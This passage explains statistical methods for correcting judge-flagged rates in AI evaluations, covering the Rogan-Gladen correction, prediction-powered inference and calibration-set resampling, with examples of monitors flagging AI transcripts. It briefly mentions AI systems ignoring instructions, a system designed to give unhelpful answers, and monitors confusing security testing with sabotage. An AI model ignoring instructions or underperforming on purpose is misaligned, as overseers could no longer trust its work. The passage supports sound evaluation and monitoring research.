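If a bootstrap over questions keeps all of each question's runs, its interval includes the random error in the estimated effects. The interval does not include the bias from the filter, because every resample draws from the same questions, which passed partly by luck. Measuring that bias requires new runs of those questions.

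### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Developers also use judges to estimate how often an AI system does something, such as ignoring an instruction. The share of transcripts that the judge flags is not the true rate, because it leaves out the cases the judge misses and includes its false alarms:

flagged rate = true positive rate × true rate + (1 − true negative rate) × (1 − true rate)

The true negative rate is the share of benign items that the judge leaves unflagged, or one minus the false positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

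true rate = (flagged rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.95 flags 10% of 10,000 transcripts. The corrected estimate is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. If the true negative rate is 0.93 instead, the corrected estimate is 0.03/0.73, or 4.1%.

Developers have to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, in which each item has a human label and a judge label. With 200 benign items, an estimated true negative rate of 0.95 has a standard error of 0.015, so the real value could easily be 0.93. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

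[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × t₀(1 − t₀)/m₀ + θ² × t₁(1 − t₁)/m₁] / (t₀ + t₁ − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate among n test items, θ is the corrected rate, t₀ and t₁ are the true negative and true positive rates, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of benign and harmful calibration items. With 200 calibration items of each kind, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 2.8% to 10.5%.

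If the developers resampled only the 10,000 test transcripts, they would get an interval of 5.9% to 7.5%, and intervals built this way would contain the true rate in only about 31% of experiments. They also have to resample the calibration set. In each resample, they draw the test items, harmful calibration items and benign calibration items separately, recalculate all three rates and apply the correction. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, resamples its annotated data and its tasks together in this way.

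About 94% of the variance in this example comes from the benign calibration items. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the human labels between benign and harmful items. Here, the rule assigns about 4.5 times as many labels to benign items as to harmful ones, which reduces the standard error from 2.0 to 1.6 points with the same 400 labels.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the effect of treating the calibration as exact. They used a related method that rescales a cheap judge's scores to match labels from a better source, in this case GPT-5 rather than people. When they ignored the uncertainty in the rescaling, their 95% intervals contained the target in only 15% to 52% of trials. Repeating the rescaling in every bootstrap resample and adding a bias correction raised this to between 93% and 99%. The experiment tests the statistics but not whether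 GPT-5's labels were right.

Omitting the correction is usually worse. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7, the ordinary interval around the flagged rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where missed cases and false alarms canceled out.

### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate the judge's two error rates. It starts from human labels on a random sample and uses the judge to adjust for that sample being unusual:

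estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate on the other items − flagged rate on the human-labelled items)

If the judge flags a smaller share of the human-labelled sample than of the other transcripts, the sample probably contains too few positive cases, so the method raises the estimate. The original method sets λ, the weight given to the judge's labels, to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge can have almost no effect on the estimate.

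The table continues the example, now with human labels on 400 randomly chosen transcripts and only judge labels on 10,000 others.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.25 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.25 points |
| PPI++, λ about 0.5 | 1.0 points |

With the best λ, the 10,000 judge labels are worth about 240 extra human labels. The other two methods do no better than the 400 human labels alone, even though this judge is fairly good.

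Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the Rogan-Gladen correction has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is the most precise of the three. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using human labels for 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. With the Rogan-Gladen correction they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost useless for a rate between 0 and 1.

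However, an ordinary 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges apparently did not make the estimates more precise, which isn't surprising given how poorly they predicted the votes. Their true positive and true negative rates added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than chance.

Other work also suggests that judges save few labels on subjective preferences. Lee and colleagues show that when a judge is equally accurate on both classes, the Rogan-Gladen correction can beat human labels alone only if that accuracy is above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes met their condition, though one did on an easier benchmark. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with only 68% of about 55,000 human preferences. *The RAT* (2026) concludes that when a judge has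 a high false positive rate, even a large number of its labels can't replace a modest number of human ones.

Plain prediction-powered inference can make estimates much less accurate if the judge's scores are on the wrong scale. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated win rates from 100 human labels plus a judge's scores, and the mean squared error was about 350 times that of the human labels alone. With the scores rescaled first, the estimates were only about 2% better than those from the human labels alone.

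Prediction-powered inference also requires the human-labelled items to resemble the rest. Harmful transcripts often make up half of a monitor's test set. If the developers in the example took their human labels from such a set, the method with λ at 1 would estimate the true rate as 17.5% instead of 6.7%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't have this problem, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled items as on the rest. This makes it more practical for rare behaviour, where a random sample of 400 transcripts might contain no harmful ones.

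### Where the correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by Youden's index, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. If the index is close to zero, small errors in the numerator become large errors in the estimate. The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing, because the corrected rate is then zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a commercial AI agent in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

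When a behaviour is rare, its estimated rate is very sensitive to false positives. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), if 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes the flagged rate about 90% too high. The correction removes this bias only if the false positive rate is known precisely. Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 flags 0.19% of all items and none of 3,000 benign calibration items. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, so the true rate of the behaviour could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.2%, before accounting for other errors.

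Developers make a more dangerous mistake when they estimate a judge's error rates on one AI system and apply them to another. Fiedler compared how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
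| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign, further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. The judge's Youden index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates could describe both. PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval still excluded the true lead.

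Fiedler recommends reporting each model's index and an interval for the difference. If that interval excludes zero, the developers shouldn't share a calibration set. Sharing can still fail when the interval includes zero, as it did on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate but the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest auditing an existing calibration with 50 to 200 new labels for each new system or time period. In their experiment, the audit correctly rejected a system designed to give unhelpful answers, whose quality the calibrated judge overstated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an audit of this size can't reliably detect small shifts, so passing it doesn't show that the old calibration is still accurate. For the judge that flagged 10% of transcripts, 100 labels would reliably detect only a shift of about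 5.5 points or more, and the estimated rate was just 6.7%.

Rerunning the judge can't replace human labels either. Some statistical models estimate error rates from repeated judge labels alone by assuming that the judge's mistakes on an item are independent between runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) examines this assumption with 52,500 judgements from seven models and proposes a model for correlated answers. If a monitor always mistakes authorised security testing for sabotage, ten runs would give ten identical flags, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the flags were correct.

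### Do narrow intervals give false confidence?

One could object that an interval that leaves out all these errors does more harm than good, because readers assume a 95% interval covers everything that might be wrong. Fiedler's biology comparison supports the objection, because a reader who saw only the interval of −49 to −19 would have been surer of the wrong answer than one who saw no interval. Collecting more test items makes this worse, since the interval shrinks around the same biased value.

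Sampling error alone is often enough to prevent a conclusion. If one monitor leads another by 1 point and the paired interval extends 3 points to either side, the test can't show which is better, even if every label is correct and the transcripts match those in deployment. Accounting for other sources of error would only add to the uncertainty.

Comparisons between monitors are also less affected by some of the omitted errors. If a random 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured difference in accuracy between two monitors is on average 90% of the true one, so a 3-point lead shrinks to 2.7 points but keeps its sign. This no longer holds if the label errors favour one monitor. For example, if a language model wrote the labels, a monitor built on the same model may make the same mistakes, which would then be scored as correct.

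The reply is convincing for differences inside the interval, but it doesn't answer the objection for differences outside it. A significant lead could still come from biased labels or an unrepresentative set of transcripts, and only varying the labels and transcripts can rule this out. Fiedler advises stating which kinds of randomness an interval reflects. For a test of two monitors, one sentence next to the result is enough to say that the interval reflects variation from sampling new transcripts from the same five environments, with the labels, prompts and model versions held fixed.
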